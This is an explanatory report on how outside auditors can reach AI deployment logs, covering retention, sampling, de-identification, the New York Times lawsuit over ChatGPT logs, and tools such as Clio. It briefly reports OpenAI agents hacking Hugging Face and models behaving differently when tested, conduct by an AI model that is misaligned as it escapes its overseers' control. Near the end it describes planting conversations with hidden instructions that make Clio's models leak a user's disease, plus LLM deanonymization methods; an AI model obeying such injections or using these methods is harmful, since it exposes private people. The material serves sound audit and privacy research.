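# How third-party auditors get access to AI deployment logs

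## What deployment logs contain and why outsiders want to see them

Deployment logs are records of an AI system in use, kept by the provider that runs it, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. They include what people typed, what the model produced, which tools it used, the time and the account. A transcript is the full record of one conversation, or of one run by an AI agent, a model that works through a task in many steps with little supervision. Providers keep logs to operate the service and to catch people who misuse it. Auditors are outside parties that check a provider's claims or investigate an incident. They want to read the logs because these are often the only evidence of what a system did once people were using it.

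In their survey *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel and colleagues (2024) explain that assessing a model after its release requires data on how people use it. They knew of no provider that had made such data widely available, or even metadata that would protect users' privacy, though volunteers had donated some conversations to research collections. Besides privacy, they pointed to confusion over who is responsible for providing access when one company builds its product on another company's model, since the logs could reveal how that product works.

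### Customer conversations and internal agent transcripts

Customer conversations come from the public and from businesses that use the model. People tell chatbots about their health, their marriages and their employers, so the main worry about opening these logs is the privacy of the users and of anyone they mention.

Internal agent transcripts record agents writing code, running experiments or taking tests inside the provider. Few members of the public appear in them, but they contain information about unreleased models, research methods and chains of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers or acts. Providers guard all of these as trade secrets. When the evaluation group METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face, it could read about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the published report to thirty verbatim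 snippets of that reasoning, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

The same two concerns come up in the wider debate over audits. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, name confidential business information and privacy as the reasons companies resist giving auditors access to their models. The two kinds of log can also overlap. For example, a customer's coding agent leaves a transcript full of the customer's source code, so the transcript is a customer record that may also contain trade secrets.

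### One record, field by field

The record below is invented. A pharmacy chain has built a help service on a provider's model, and a customer named Marta has asked it a question.

| Field | Entry | Use to an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 November 2026, 21:14:07 UTC | Puts events in order |
| Account | Pharmacy chain no. 58213, end user no. 77 | Counts how many people a fault reached |
| Model version | Build of 28 October | Ties the fault to one version |
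| System prompt (standing instructions from the business) | Answer questions about medicines from the official leaflets | Separates the business's choices from the model's errors |
| User's prompt | Marta, from Lund, forgot yesterday's blood-pressure tablet and asks whether to take two today | Gives the real request in the user's own words |
| Chain of thought | Plan to look up the leaflet first | Hints at why the model acted as it did |
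| Tool call and result | Leaflet search; the leaflet warns against a double dose | Locates the fault before or after the search |
| Output | Advice to take two tablets | The harmful answer itself |
| Classifier label (from the provider's automatic filter) | Medical, low risk | Exposes a miss by the filter |
| Deletion date | 3 December 2026 | Sets the auditor's deadline |

Someone who saw only the output would know that the model gave bad advice. The rest of the record narrows down the cause by showing that the search worked, the model contradicted what it had found, and the filter let the answer through. The same record also puts the user's privacy at risk. Even without the account number, it would show that she is called Marta, comes from Lund and has high blood pressure.

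Real logs contain much the same things. The monitoring logs for OpenAI's API, which businesses use to send requests to its models, can contain prompts, responses and data derived from them, such as classifier outputs. In an agent's transcript, the rows for reasoning, tool calls and results repeat for as long as the agent works, and most of the transcripts METR read were very long.

### From a record to an audit finding

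Before a record can support a finding, someone has to record it, retain it, select it, deliver it, analyse it and report on it.

The provider's engineers decide what the system records. If they had not stored the result of the leaflet search, nobody could later tell that the search had given the model the right answer. The pharmacy chain may keep a second log, because it runs the product that Marta used. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), a paper on the design of audit bodies, classifies operational logs and complaint records as "downstream information", which arises where people deploy and use a system. The developer holds "upstream information", which is about training and testing. If Marta complains, she will probably complain to the pharmacy, so an auditor who visits only the provider will miss her complaint.

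How long a conversation is kept depends on the provider's default period, the customer's contract, whether the user deletes it and, in some places, the law. The provider normally chooses which conversations to share, since only its staff can search the store. If they pull every conversation labeled "medical, high risk", Marta's is left out. The provider also decides how to share the data. It may send a file, show the logs on a screen at its offices or provide a single figure, and it may remove names or reasoning first.

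The auditor analyzes the records if it has access to them; otherwise, the provider does the analysis and gives the auditor only the results. The auditor writes the report, though the contract may let the provider remove passages before publication.

So unless the parties agree otherwise, the provider controls the first four steps, and even skilled work at the fifth cannot recover a record lost earlier. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) similarly finds that technical readiness depends on the provider. It examines twenty mechanisms for monitoring AI systems in use, verifying claims about them and enforcing rules on them. Fifteen already rely on technology in commercial production, but they are ready to use only if the company serving the model cooperates.

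### What the logs lack

AI providers usually keep logs of business traffic for no more than 30 days. OpenAI keeps its API monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, and longer where the law requires it or where it needs them to prevent harm. According to *How long do you store my organization's data?*, Anthropic deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, with similar exceptions. The compliance logs that OpenAI offers its enterprise customers also last 30 days, and customers who want a longer history must download them continuously. An auditor who starts in January will therefore find little from early November, and an audit that takes months can lose the logs from its first weeks before it ends, unless the provider agrees to preserve them.

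The records that survive are a skewed sample. Providers keep conversations that their automatic filters flag, so the older records are mostly cases the filters caught. An auditor who wants to know how often the filters miss something also needs the unflagged conversations, but those expire, including Marta's.

When users delete a conversation in Anthropic's consumer products, it disappears from their chat history immediately and from the company's back-end storage within 30 days, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*

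Zero-retention contracts leave a larger gap in the logs. When OpenAI approves a customer for zero data retention, it keeps that customer's content out of its monitoring logs, except for images that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material, which it retains for human review. OpenAI also holds account, usage and billing data, which it treats separately from customer content. An auditor might learn from this data that a bank called the model a million times, but not what the bank asked.

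This gap has begun to close for the strongest models. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days' retention for its Mythos-class models, even for customers with zero-retention terms, as its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains. Similarly, OpenAI reserves the right to notify a customer that a particular model no longer qualifies for zero retention, and then to keep and review the content that its classifiers flag. Both companies made these changes for their own safety monitoring. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the retained conversations, but a small set of approved reviewers can in some cases, such as when a filter flags something. Outside auditors benefit from the policy only because the records exist.

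Some traffic never reaches the provider's logs. When people download a model and run it on their own machines, its maker receives no logs. When an agent passes data to an outside service, that service's retention policy governs the data there, so a company that has no contract with the auditor may hold part of the record of the agent's activity.

Logs can also be stored in different places. When customers use Anthropic's covered models through Amazon's or Google's cloud, the retained data stays in that cloud.

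### Questions that testing from outside cannot answer

Auditors can also test a model directly, and most outside evaluation of AI works this way. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) grades such access from black-box (send queries and read the answers) through grey-box (see some internal quantities, such as the probabilities behind each word) to white-box (see everything inside the model and retrain it). Even full white-box access does not by itself show an auditor what people have asked the model.

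Logs matter most for estimating how often a harm occurs. Let *p(x)* be the share of real requests of kind *x*, and *h(x)* the rate of harmful answers to those requests. The overall rate of harmful answers is the sum of *p(x)h(x)* over all kinds of request. Testers can estimate *h(x)* for the kinds they think to try, but only the logs contain *p(x)*. Suppose tests find that a model gives bad advice on 5% of questions about missed doses, and the service handles 100 million conversations a day. If one conversation in 10,000 concerns a missed dose, the model gives bad advice in about 500 conversations a day. If one in 100 does, the same test result implies about 50,000.

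Audits for unfair treatment have the same problem. Goyal and colleagues trained small networks to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, and those averages have to be calculated over a population. They could generate artificial populations because they had built the models they were auditing. An auditor of a live service would want the real population. Goyal and colleagues mention logs as another kind of access that others could study in the same way.

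Logs also don't show whether Marta took the two tablets the model advised. An auditor can count harmful outputs, but that count may be a poor guide to injury.

Auditors also want logs so they can investigate incidents. If an agent deletes a customer's database, running it again will not show what it did in the hour before, because models choose their words partly at random and the agent's surroundings have changed. Reuel and colleagues note that companies often replace commercial models without notice, so the model may have changed too. In the Hugging Face case, METR could not query the main model at all.

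Misuse by customers is often visible only across many requests. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one forbidden request, hoping one gets through. Each looks like an oddity on its own. Outside testers can't see this pattern because they see only their own requests.

A model may also behave differently when it can tell that someone is testing it. Records of ordinary use are less affected by this problem, though an agent may be wrong about who will read its transcript.

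Testing is still needed alongside logs. If nobody has yet asked for help with a dangerous task, the logs don't show whether the model could give it, and safeguards on the live service hide some of what the model could do without them.

### Three ways to reach the records

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors should have deep and secure access. Deep access means access to non-public information in proportion to the claim under audit. At a minimum, auditors can query the system freely, and for higher levels of confidence they also need model internals, incident reports and decision records. The paper lists system logs among the things a company might open to auditors. Secure access means that auditors work on monitored devices, in controlled environments or on the company's premises, under enforceable confidentiality duties. The company should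 also be unable to watch or influence the auditors' tests.

They want random sampling of logs at the highest levels of assurance, to catch a company that withholds evidence or shows only selected evidence. At the level they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors still assume that the sampled areas are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them. These are large assumptions for logs, and how large depends on which of three arrangements the parties choose.

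In a handover, the auditor receives a copy of the records, either raw or de-identified, meaning that details that could identify a person have been removed or replaced. The auditor can search the copy by any method, change the question partway through and reread odd transcripts. But personal details can also leak from the copy, and the auditor can't confirm from the copy alone that it is complete. News publishers suing OpenAI over copyright sought ChatGPT conversations this way.

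In a provider-run query, the auditor asks a question and the provider searches its own logs and passes on only the result, such as the number of November conversations in which the model advised a double dose. If the search missed Marta's conversation, the auditor would have no way of knowing. Remote execution is a stronger variant, in which the auditor's own code runs on the provider's machines and the provider approves what comes out. Reuel and colleagues point to a framework of this sort, where outsiders propose queries, run the approved ones and see only the authorised results.

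A custodian is a neutral party that holds the logs, or controls access to them, for both sides. It can run or supervise the auditor's searches, so that the provider does not learn every question and the auditor does not see every conversation. Such arrangements are further developed in medicine than in AI. Reuel and colleagues offer as a model OpenSAFELY, a platform on which academics analyse patients' pseudonymised health records. The records stay in place, researchers do not see the raw data, and the platform is open about how researchers use it. A custodian still depends on the provider for what goes into the store, and both sides must agree on a custodian, which may be hard during a dispute.

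These arrangements differ in privacy, completeness and trust. Privacy is how well an audit keeps people from learning about an identifiable person. It covers Marta and anyone she mentions, and exposure to the provider's own staff counts as well as exposure to the auditor. The provider's trade secrets are a separate concern, although the same restrictions often protect both.

Completeness is the extent to which the auditor's evidence includes all the records that bear on the question. A record can be missing because it no longer exists, which routinely happens even with honest providers, or because nobody passed it on. Brundage and colleagues use "completeness problem" more broadly to mean the difficulty of confirming that a company has revealed every relevant system, training run and internal process.

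Trust here means what the auditor, and anyone who relies on the audit, must accept on another party's word because they cannot check it. An arrangement that needs less trust is better. A company attestation is a formal statement by the provider that the auditor cannot check, such as a statement that its search covered all of November's logs. When the provider runs the queries, the auditor relies almost entirely on attestations. If the provider hands over logs, the auditor no longer has to trust its counting but still has to trust its selection. A custodian takes on part of the trust otherwise placed in the provider, so it must be trustworthy.

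## Giving the auditor a copy of the records

The best-documented handover so far came from a lawsuit in which The New York Times and other publishers obtained 20 million ChatGPT conversations from OpenAI. This took about a year and a half of requests and motions, and the two sides still dispute what OpenAI provided.

### How a handover works

The parties start by drawing a sample, since a provider with billions of conversations can't sensibly copy them all. They must decide which product and which months the sample covers, and whether to include deleted or temporary chats. Then they argue about its size, which matters most when the auditor is looking for something rare. If a behavior occurs in a share *p* of conversations and the sample holds *n* conversations, the auditor should expect about *np* cases, and the estimated rate will typically be off by a fraction of about 1/√(*np*). Something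 that happens once in a million conversations would turn up about 20 times in a sample of 20 million, giving an error of roughly 22%. A sample of 120 million would contain about 120 cases and reduce the error to about 9%, but it would also expose six times as many conversations.

The provider then de-identifies the sample. OpenAI warned that raw chats often run past 5,000 words and may contain addresses or passwords, The Decoder reported. OpenAI estimated that preparing 20 million chats would take about 12 weeks, and 120 million about 36 weeks. The provider does this work before anyone outside sees the records, so it decides which words count as personal.

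The auditor receives the records under a confidentiality agreement or, in court, a protective order, which limits who may see them and what they may do with them. The auditor might not get a copy to keep. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the company gives the publishers access under controls meant to stop the Times from copying or printing anything that isn't directly relevant. Earlier in the same case, OpenAI let the publishers inspect its training data only in a "sandbox", a tightly controlled setup in a single room in San Francisco. The publishers, who file jointly as News Plaintiffs (2026), complained that OpenAI refused to install some of their software, shut down searches that were still running and erased the results of others. OpenAI answers that the Times had asked for the change that erased those files, and that the Times only needed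 to run the searches again.

To analyze the records, the auditor has to know what each field means, and the provider may not be able to explain. OpenAI told the publishers in March 2025 that it had no documentation covering all the fields in its conversation logs.

When the work ends, the auditor destroys the copy and certifies that it has done so. Nobody outside the auditor's organization can fully check this, so the provider and its users have to trust the auditor. Any passages quoted in the auditor's report will remain.

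### The fight over 20 million conversations

The Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company had copied millions of Times articles to train its models and that ChatGPT sometimes repeated them word for word, which both sides call regurgitation. Other publishers sued too, and one court in New York now hears the cases together. The best evidence of how often ChatGPT regurgitated articles to users was in the logs.

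The publishers originally wanted 1.4 billion conversations, according to Anderson Kill's *AI Weekly Update for the Week of November 2, 2025* (2025), a law firm's bulletin. In July 2025 they asked the court to make OpenAI hand over 120 million, from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI offered 20 million with personal details removed and called that "surely more than enough". The publishers accepted, but kept the right to ask for more. National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) puts the sample at 0.5% of OpenAI's logs, which would mean about 4 billion conversations in total. But it also puts the total at tens of billions, which would make the sample 0.2% at most.

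In October 2025 OpenAI offered instead to run search terms over the 20 million conversations itself and hand over only those that involved the publishers' works. The next day the publishers went back to court and asked for all 20 million.

OpenAI's (2025) strongest argument to the district judge was that, by the publishers' own admission, more than 99.99% of the 20 million conversations had nothing to do with their claims. If that is right, a good search would have exposed fewer than 2,000 of them. OpenAI also argued that disclosure on this scale broke the federal rule that evidence-gathering must be proportionate to the case. The publishers wanted the logs by 14 November, and OpenAI warned that handing them over before it had finished de-identifying them would greatly increase the privacy risk.

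News Plaintiffs (2025) called the privacy concern a pretext. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles the evidence disputes, was also suspicious, because OpenAI had spent time and money de-identifying all 20 million conversations while refusing to hand them over. She wrote that OpenAI had either meant to produce them and changed its mind or never meant to, and neither looked good for the company. But the privacy at stake belongs to the users, and OpenAI's mixed motives for defending it don't make it less important.

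On 7 November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the whole sample, and she later refused to reconsider. According to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), she concluded that a complete analysis also needed the seemingly irrelevant logs, partly because of OpenAI's own defence. OpenAI relies on fair use, a US doctrine that allows some copying without permission, and courts weigh harm to the market for the original work, among other things. Someone who gets the day's news from ChatGPT instead of a newspaper's site may be part of that harm even if the answer copies nothing, and a search for the publishers' text would miss that conversation.

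Wang accepted that users' privacy interests were "sincere" but thought three measures protected them well enough: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the de-identification, and the existing protective order.

District Judge Sidney Stein affirmed her orders on 5 January 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes his finding that they were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", a standard that gives magistrate judges considerable leeway. He knew of no rule that required a court to choose the least burdensome form of disclosure. OpenAI had relied on a securities case about wiretapped phone calls, but Stein rejected the comparison because ChatGPT's users had voluntarily given their messages to OpenAI.

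That last argument seems weak. A man who tells ChatGPT about his divorce has chosen to share it with OpenAI but not with a newspaper's lawyers, and his wife hasn't chosen to share it with anyone. The case for the order rests much more on the safeguards and on the limits of letting one side run the searches. National Law Review points out that when one side controls the index and the matching rules, the other can't check that a search was complete or test a different theory.

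### What arrived

OpenAI delivered the sample on 15 December 2025, while its appeal was still pending. Its AI redaction tool had made more than 19 billion redactions. At a hearing a month later, Wang calculated that this came to over a thousand per log, and said OpenAI had added layers "to the point that the data is unusable". OpenAI described the redactions as "intentionally robust". It produced a less redacted version on 22 January, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. The publishers say this version still hides some of their own names and web domains, which interferes with their searches.

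These details come from the motion for sanctions that News Plaintiffs filed against OpenAI in July 2026, so they are one side's account. Wang had ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to preserve logs that it would otherwise delete. The publishers also allege that the company kept deleting logs, lost over a million of the conversations chosen for the sample and replaced them with others. They say it replaced another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. The replaced conversations made up nearly a tenth of the sample, and the publishers argue that replacing them skewed it away from conversations in which ChatGPT had looked up their articles online.

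They also accuse OpenAI of telling the court that it couldn't readily search its logs when it already held 78 million de-identified conversations, collected by June 2023 for an internal project on regurgitation. Crane-Newman, writing for the New York Daily News, one of the plaintiffs, points out in *Newspaper groups seek 'serious sanctions' against OpenAI* that the public version of the motion leaves out the key testimony, so outsiders can't judge this accusation. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false". In August it told the court that it had neither violated the preservation order nor misrepresented what it could search, according to Moreno (2026) in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*.

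In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs from before it installed a filter to block regurgitation, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In May OpenAI said that since April 2025 the publishers had been able to inspect the 78 million conversations, which were among the training data. The publishers reply that OpenAI had spent months opposing the release of the same files on privacy grounds.

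OpenAI fought to withhold the sample but now relies on it in asking the district judge to rule without a trial. The publishers, who had sought the sample, now want the court to bar OpenAI from using it. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the judge had still not ruled on OpenAI's request at the start of November.

### Litigants are not auditors

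The publishers want evidence for one side of a lawsuit, and OpenAI has a strong reason to give them no more than it must. An auditor is supposed to be neutral and may be paid by the provider. The publishers also had a judge who could order disclosure, reject the first delivery and demand another, while an auditor working under contract can rely only on the contract. So the case probably overstates how difficult a willing provider would make access, and also how much an auditor could get from an unwilling one.

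The same practical problems can arise in an audit, though. The provider knows how its logs are stored and the auditor doesn't, so a claim that the logs can't be searched can settle much of a dispute before anyone can check it. According to the publishers' motion, OpenAI keeps ChatGPT's logs in searchable form for 30 days, then deletes them or compresses them for long-term storage, where they are slow and expensive to search. An auditor who gets the provider to set a sample aside on the first day avoids both problems. It would also be wise to test a small de-identified batch before the provider processes millions of records. If the publishers had seen a thousand redacted conversations in the autumn of 2025, they could have raised the problem months before the deadline.

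### Taking people out of the text

It is easy to start de-identifying a table by dropping the column of names, but in free text, software first has to find the personal details. It usually uses rules to catch details with a fixed format, such as email addresses and card numbers, and a trained model to pick out names, employers and places from the words around them. The software then deletes each detail or replaces it with a label or an invented substitute.

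Marta, the pharmacy customer in the invented record, said she was from Lund and had missed a blood-pressure tablet. The tool would change this to "a person from a place" who had missed a tablet, and an auditor could still see that the advice was wrong. But if she had also said that she teaches Latin at the only school in town that offers it and plays the organ on Sundays, most tools would leave both details in, because neither is a name or a number. Many people in town could then identify her.

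A tool that caught 99% of personal details would still leave 200,000 in a sample of 20 million conversations, if each conversation held one on average. A tool can also remove too much, which is especially damaging in a search for copied journalism. News stories are full of names, places and dates, so masking them breaks up the sentences the search has to match. Nobody can tell how many copied passages the remaining redactions in the OpenAI sample conceal.

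Research suggests that personal details turn up in unexpected parts of chatbot logs. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah et al., 2024) examined a public collection of real chatbot conversations and found personal information in 48% of the translation requests and 16% of the code-editing ones. This makes sense, since people paste in letters they can't read or scripts that contain a customer's details. The study also found that detecting names and numbers wasn't enough to catch all the sensitive material, because people wrote about things like their sexual preferences and drug habits without giving either.

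An auditor needs to follow one user across many conversations to spot an attacker who sends hundreds of variations on a forbidden request. If the provider replaces each account number with a random code, the auditor can still do this, but the code also lets a reader combine clues about one person. In 2006 AOL released about 20 million search queries from some 650,000 people, with a number in place of each name. The numbers let reporters at The New York Times link the searches of user 4417749, who had looked for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, and for several people called Arnold. They soon found Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow.

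### Putting a name back

To re-identify someone, an attacker needs a few details that are distinctive in combination and an outside source that links the same details to a name. Matching them used to take a person patient work, as it did with Thelma Arnold, but language models can now do it with little human effort.

Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used ordinary AI models with web search on interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published without names. The models linked six of 24 interviews to particular scientific works, which revealed the works' authors and in some cases identified the person interviewed. Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, automated the whole process. Their system extracts identifying details from a person's writing, searches for candidates with similar profiles, and reasons about the best few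 to rule out false matches. At its best, it matched 68% of the people in a test, with nine in ten of its matches correct, while the best older method matched almost none.

Both results probably exaggerate the danger to an average ChatGPT user. Scientists who describe their published work are among the easiest people to identify, and the other attack needs a public profile to match against. Marta's question about one tablet would not identify her. The risk falls on people who write at length about an unusual life, who may also be harmed most by being identified.

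The court's first safeguard, the smaller sample, protects people less than it seems to. Suppose OpenAI's store held 10 billion conversations, so that each had a 1 in 500 chance of being picked. Someone who had used ChatGPT only once or twice would almost certainly not be in the sample. Someone with 1,000 conversations would have about an 86% chance of having at least one in it, though readers without account codes couldn't link it to any of that person's other conversations.

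A handover also can't offer the mathematical guarantee of differential privacy, which adds random noise to published totals, because the auditor gets text and not totals. The remaining protection is control over the people who read the text, such as a ban on trying to identify anyone, a locked-down machine, a record of who opened what, and serious penalties. National Law Review likewise describes de-identification as a way to reduce the risk and not as a guarantee, and says access controls can matter as much as the redaction method. With those controls, and where privacy law allows the transfer, handing over a modest sample looks defensible. But OpenAI was right that a handover exposes far more people than a search would.

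### What only the full records allow

The easiest benefit to measure is a base rate, meaning how often something happens among all conversations. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that the company's expert found 24 verbatim regurgitations of the publishers' articles in the 20 million conversations. That is 0.00012%, or one conversation in about 830,000. The experts for the Times and the Daily News papers got 0.00011% in their own analysis. Opposing experts rarely agree this closely, and they could here because both had the records. They still disagree about how OpenAI selected and redacted the sample.

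Testing could not have produced that number. OpenAI's expert also prompted the company's models about 710 of the articles and found no regurgitation in over 68,000 answers. In a second experiment, the expert tried to force the models to repeat 19 works, and they reproduced 2.3% of the text on average. The first result suggests that regurgitation never happens, and the second that it can happen when someone tries to cause it. The logs give an estimate of what users actually got in the conversations that OpenAI kept.

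A rate also depends on which conversations are in the sample. Microsoft, which faces similar claims, gave the publishers' expert 8.2 million logs from its Copilot chatbot. It says it picked them because they contained keywords linked to the publishers' websites, according to The Verge's *Microsoft says virtually nobody was grabbing NYT articles through its chatbot*. The share of those logs that contains copied text can't be applied to Copilot as a whole without knowing how many conversations lacked the keywords and what those conversations contained.

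If OpenAI had handed over only the search hits, as it offered, they might well have been enough to produce its figure of 24, since the search was known to cover 20 million conversations. But the hits would not have shown how many people ask ChatGPT for news, which the argument about market harm depends on. An auditor also couldn't have used them to estimate the search's recall, which requires reading some of the conversations the search left out.

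Full records also let an auditor ask questions that nobody planned at the start. Someone counting double-dose answers in the pharmacy's logs may notice that the chatbot gets worse when customers write in Arabic, or that it keeps talking people out of calling a doctor. An auditor who has the records can check either suspicion the same afternoon. If the provider runs every search, the auditor has to write a new request, wait for an answer, and reveal its suspicion to the company.

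An auditor also needs context to interpret search results. Suppose a search finds three paragraphs of a Times article in a ChatGPT conversation. ChatGPT may have produced them from memory or fetched them from the web, or the user may have pasted them in and asked for a summary. Only the first is regurgitation of training data, but a count of matches doesn't distinguish between the three. A search for "two tablets" in the pharmacy's logs has the same problem, because it also finds answers in which the chatbot told people not to take two tablets.

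## Having the provider run the search

In a provider-run query, the records stay with the provider and only the result goes to the auditor. OpenAI's rejected offer to search the 20 million conversations was similar, but the publishers would have received the matching conversations. AI companies already run such searches to study their own users, and in 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups choose the questions.

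### From a question to an answer

Suppose an auditor wants to know how often the pharmacy chain's chatbot told customers to take a double dose in November. Someone first has to decide what counts and write a search that a computer can run. "Take two today" clearly counts, but "You could take two, but ask your pharmacist first" is harder to classify. The provider's engineers then run the search on whatever logs they still have. Other staff at the provider remove personal details and trade secrets from the results and release the rest. A mistake at any of these steps can easily go unnoticed.

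Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot of this approach with research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR. Each group wrote a list of questions for Claude, Anthropic's model, to answer about every conversation in a sample. Anthropic's staff helped phrase the questions, then ran them on WildChat, a public collection of about a million chatbot conversations. Because WildChat is public, the researchers could compare Claude's answers with the text. After a legal and privacy review, Anthropic ran the final questions on about 250,000 Claude conversations for each group. Its staff read every resulting description before sharing it.

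According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), its staff edited or removed 1.8% to 3.3% of the descriptions, which covered 3% to 4.3% of the conversations. They did this when a description explained how users had got around Claude's safeguards, and they told the researchers why. They shared most other evidence of misuse. That seems sensible for a study of how people use AI, but an auditor checking the safeguards would want the descriptions Anthropic held back.

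Marta's conversation could not have been in any of the three samples, because Anthropic left out business and API customers.

Anthropic found the pilot slow and expensive. Anthropic's own researchers revise their questions many times over several weeks. The outside groups couldn't do that with real conversations because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review.

### Searching for words

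The simplest search counts the conversations that contain a certain phrase or match a pattern, such as the 16 digits of a card number. Two people who run the same search on the same logs will get the same count. The auditor can also write the search and try it on public data before the provider runs it.

A keyword search misses anything phrased in words that aren't on its list. The pharmacy's chatbot might say "take both tablets" or "double up today", or answer Marta in Swedish. If the search finds nothing, the auditor can't tell whether the chatbot gave no bad advice or gave it in other words.

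Lists work better when the thing has a fixed name. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, took the 200 artists people most often look up on Google and counted those names in prompts asking Google's Gemini for pictures, without reading any prompts themselves. Rembrandt came first and Salvador Dalí second. Artists outside the 200 could not appear in the ranking. Sports were harder to count this way, and "football (ambiguous)" ranked second, separate from soccer and American football.

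An auditor could reasonably rely on a keyword search to find a passage from a newspaper article, a banned product's name or a password with a known format, but not to find bad medical advice, which has no fixed form.

### An AI classifier on every transcript

To catch different wordings, the provider can have an AI model read every transcript and answer a fixed question about it, such as whether the chatbot advised a double dose. Software then adds up the answers. Tucker-Ray and colleagues used 21 yes-or-no questions on 2.1 million conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes a similar OpenAI system that has five classifiers with up to 333 labels each and publishes only results that cover at least 100 users.

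The auditor gets a count, which the provider can break down by month, country or model version. How much the count means depends on the classifier's mistakes. Let *p* be the true share of conversations with bad advice, *r* the classifier's recall (the share of those conversations that it flags) and *f* the share of harmless conversations that it flags by mistake. The classifier then flags a share *q* of all conversations:

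*q = rp + f(1 − p)*

An auditor who knows *r* and *f* can work backwards to the true share, *p = (q − f)/(r − f)*.

Suppose 100 conversations in a million contain bad advice, and the classifier has 90% recall and wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations. It flags 90 real cases and about 10,000 false ones. To subtract the false alarms accurately, the auditor needs to know their rate almost exactly. If the auditor believes the rate is 0.99% when it is 1%, the estimate is about 212 cases instead of 100. If 20% of the conversations contained bad advice, the same error would barely change the estimate. Classifiers are therefore much better at measuring common behavior than rare incidents.

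Someone has to read a sample of conversations to measure *r* and *f*. In Anthropic's pilot, the outside researchers could do this only on WildChat, where people use chatbots more casually than they use Claude. Some questions that worked on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude's conversations. METR, which asked Claude to guess how long a task would have taken without AI, had better evidence for its question. METR compared Claude's guesses with the actual times from an earlier study of software developers, and the two were correlated.

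The wording of a question can also distort the results. Anthropic warns that if a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however minor. Asked about each user's attitude to running, Claude might conclude that someone who wanted book recommendations dislikes exercise. Anthropic therefore advises researchers to include an answer such as "nothing notable". Its staff removed all results for one Oxford question because they suspected that the wording had misled Claude.

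### Summaries of conversations that nobody has read

Keywords and classifiers find only what someone thought to look for. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool, published by Anthropic in December 2024, that groups similar conversations and describes each group so that analysts can notice uses they had not expected. A model reads each conversation and writes a short answer to a question such as what the user wants, leaving out private details. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers, with similar answers getting similar numbers, and sorts the answers into clusters. A second model reads a sample from each cluster and writes a title and a short summary.

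Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts. A model then reviews the remaining summaries and removes any that contain private information. Marta's conversation might be summarized as "user asks what to do after missing a dose" and grouped with hundreds of others under a title about missed medication. Because the summary was meant to capture what the user wanted, it would probably omit the chatbot's bad advice.

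Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they already knew. Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so at that price 20 million would cost less than $10,000. Clio also helped Anthropic find and ban a network of automated accounts that were producing spam for search engines.

Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and used it for the 2026 pilot. Annamalai and colleagues report that Microsoft has built a similar tool for conversations about health.

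The summaries help an auditor find out what to ask about, but they are poor for counting how often it occurs. Two runs on the same conversations produce different clusters, and a conversation that covers several topics goes into only one cluster. Anthropic's instructions also encourage the model to describe harm plainly, so a cluster's title can describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice". The 94% figure comes from a test of topics, and Anthropic warns against citing it for judgments about how Claude behaved or how users felt. It recommends classifiers for measuring how common something is. An auditor who wants to find out what to ask about and then measure it needs at least two rounds of questions.

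### Planting conversations to expose a user

Clio's privacy depends largely on language models following instructions to leave out private information. Tamkin and colleagues explain that formal privacy guarantees are difficult to apply to rich text descriptions, so they combined several imperfect protections.

Annamalai and colleagues built their own copy of Clio and attacked it. Their attacker knows the victim's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn which disease the victim discussed with the chatbot. If Clio's minimum cluster size is 50, the attacker sends the chatbot 49 conversations that mention the same details and contain hidden instructions telling Clio's models to put the disease in the summary. Clio discards a cluster of only these 49 conversations. If the victim's conversation joins them, Clio releases a summary that may name the disease. The minimum size is meant to protect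 the victim, but here it lets the attacker infer from the release that the victim's conversation is in the cluster.

The researchers tried this on 100 invented patients, each mixed with 1,000 real conversations. When Clio ran on Claude models, the attack found the right disease for 39 of the 100, compared with 22 for a model that guessed from the same facts without seeing Clio's output. A more cautious version of the attack, which answered only when a planted cluster came through, gave answers for 17 patients, all correct. Clio did worse when it ran on some other companies' models. Its last safeguard, a model that checks summaries for private information, flagged none of the 163 clusters that had exposed a disease and gave more than half of them the top privacy score.

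The attack gets harder as the number of conversations grows. When the attacker knew five symptoms, the share of exposed patients fell from 26% in a set of 1,000 conversations to 2% in a set of 100,000.

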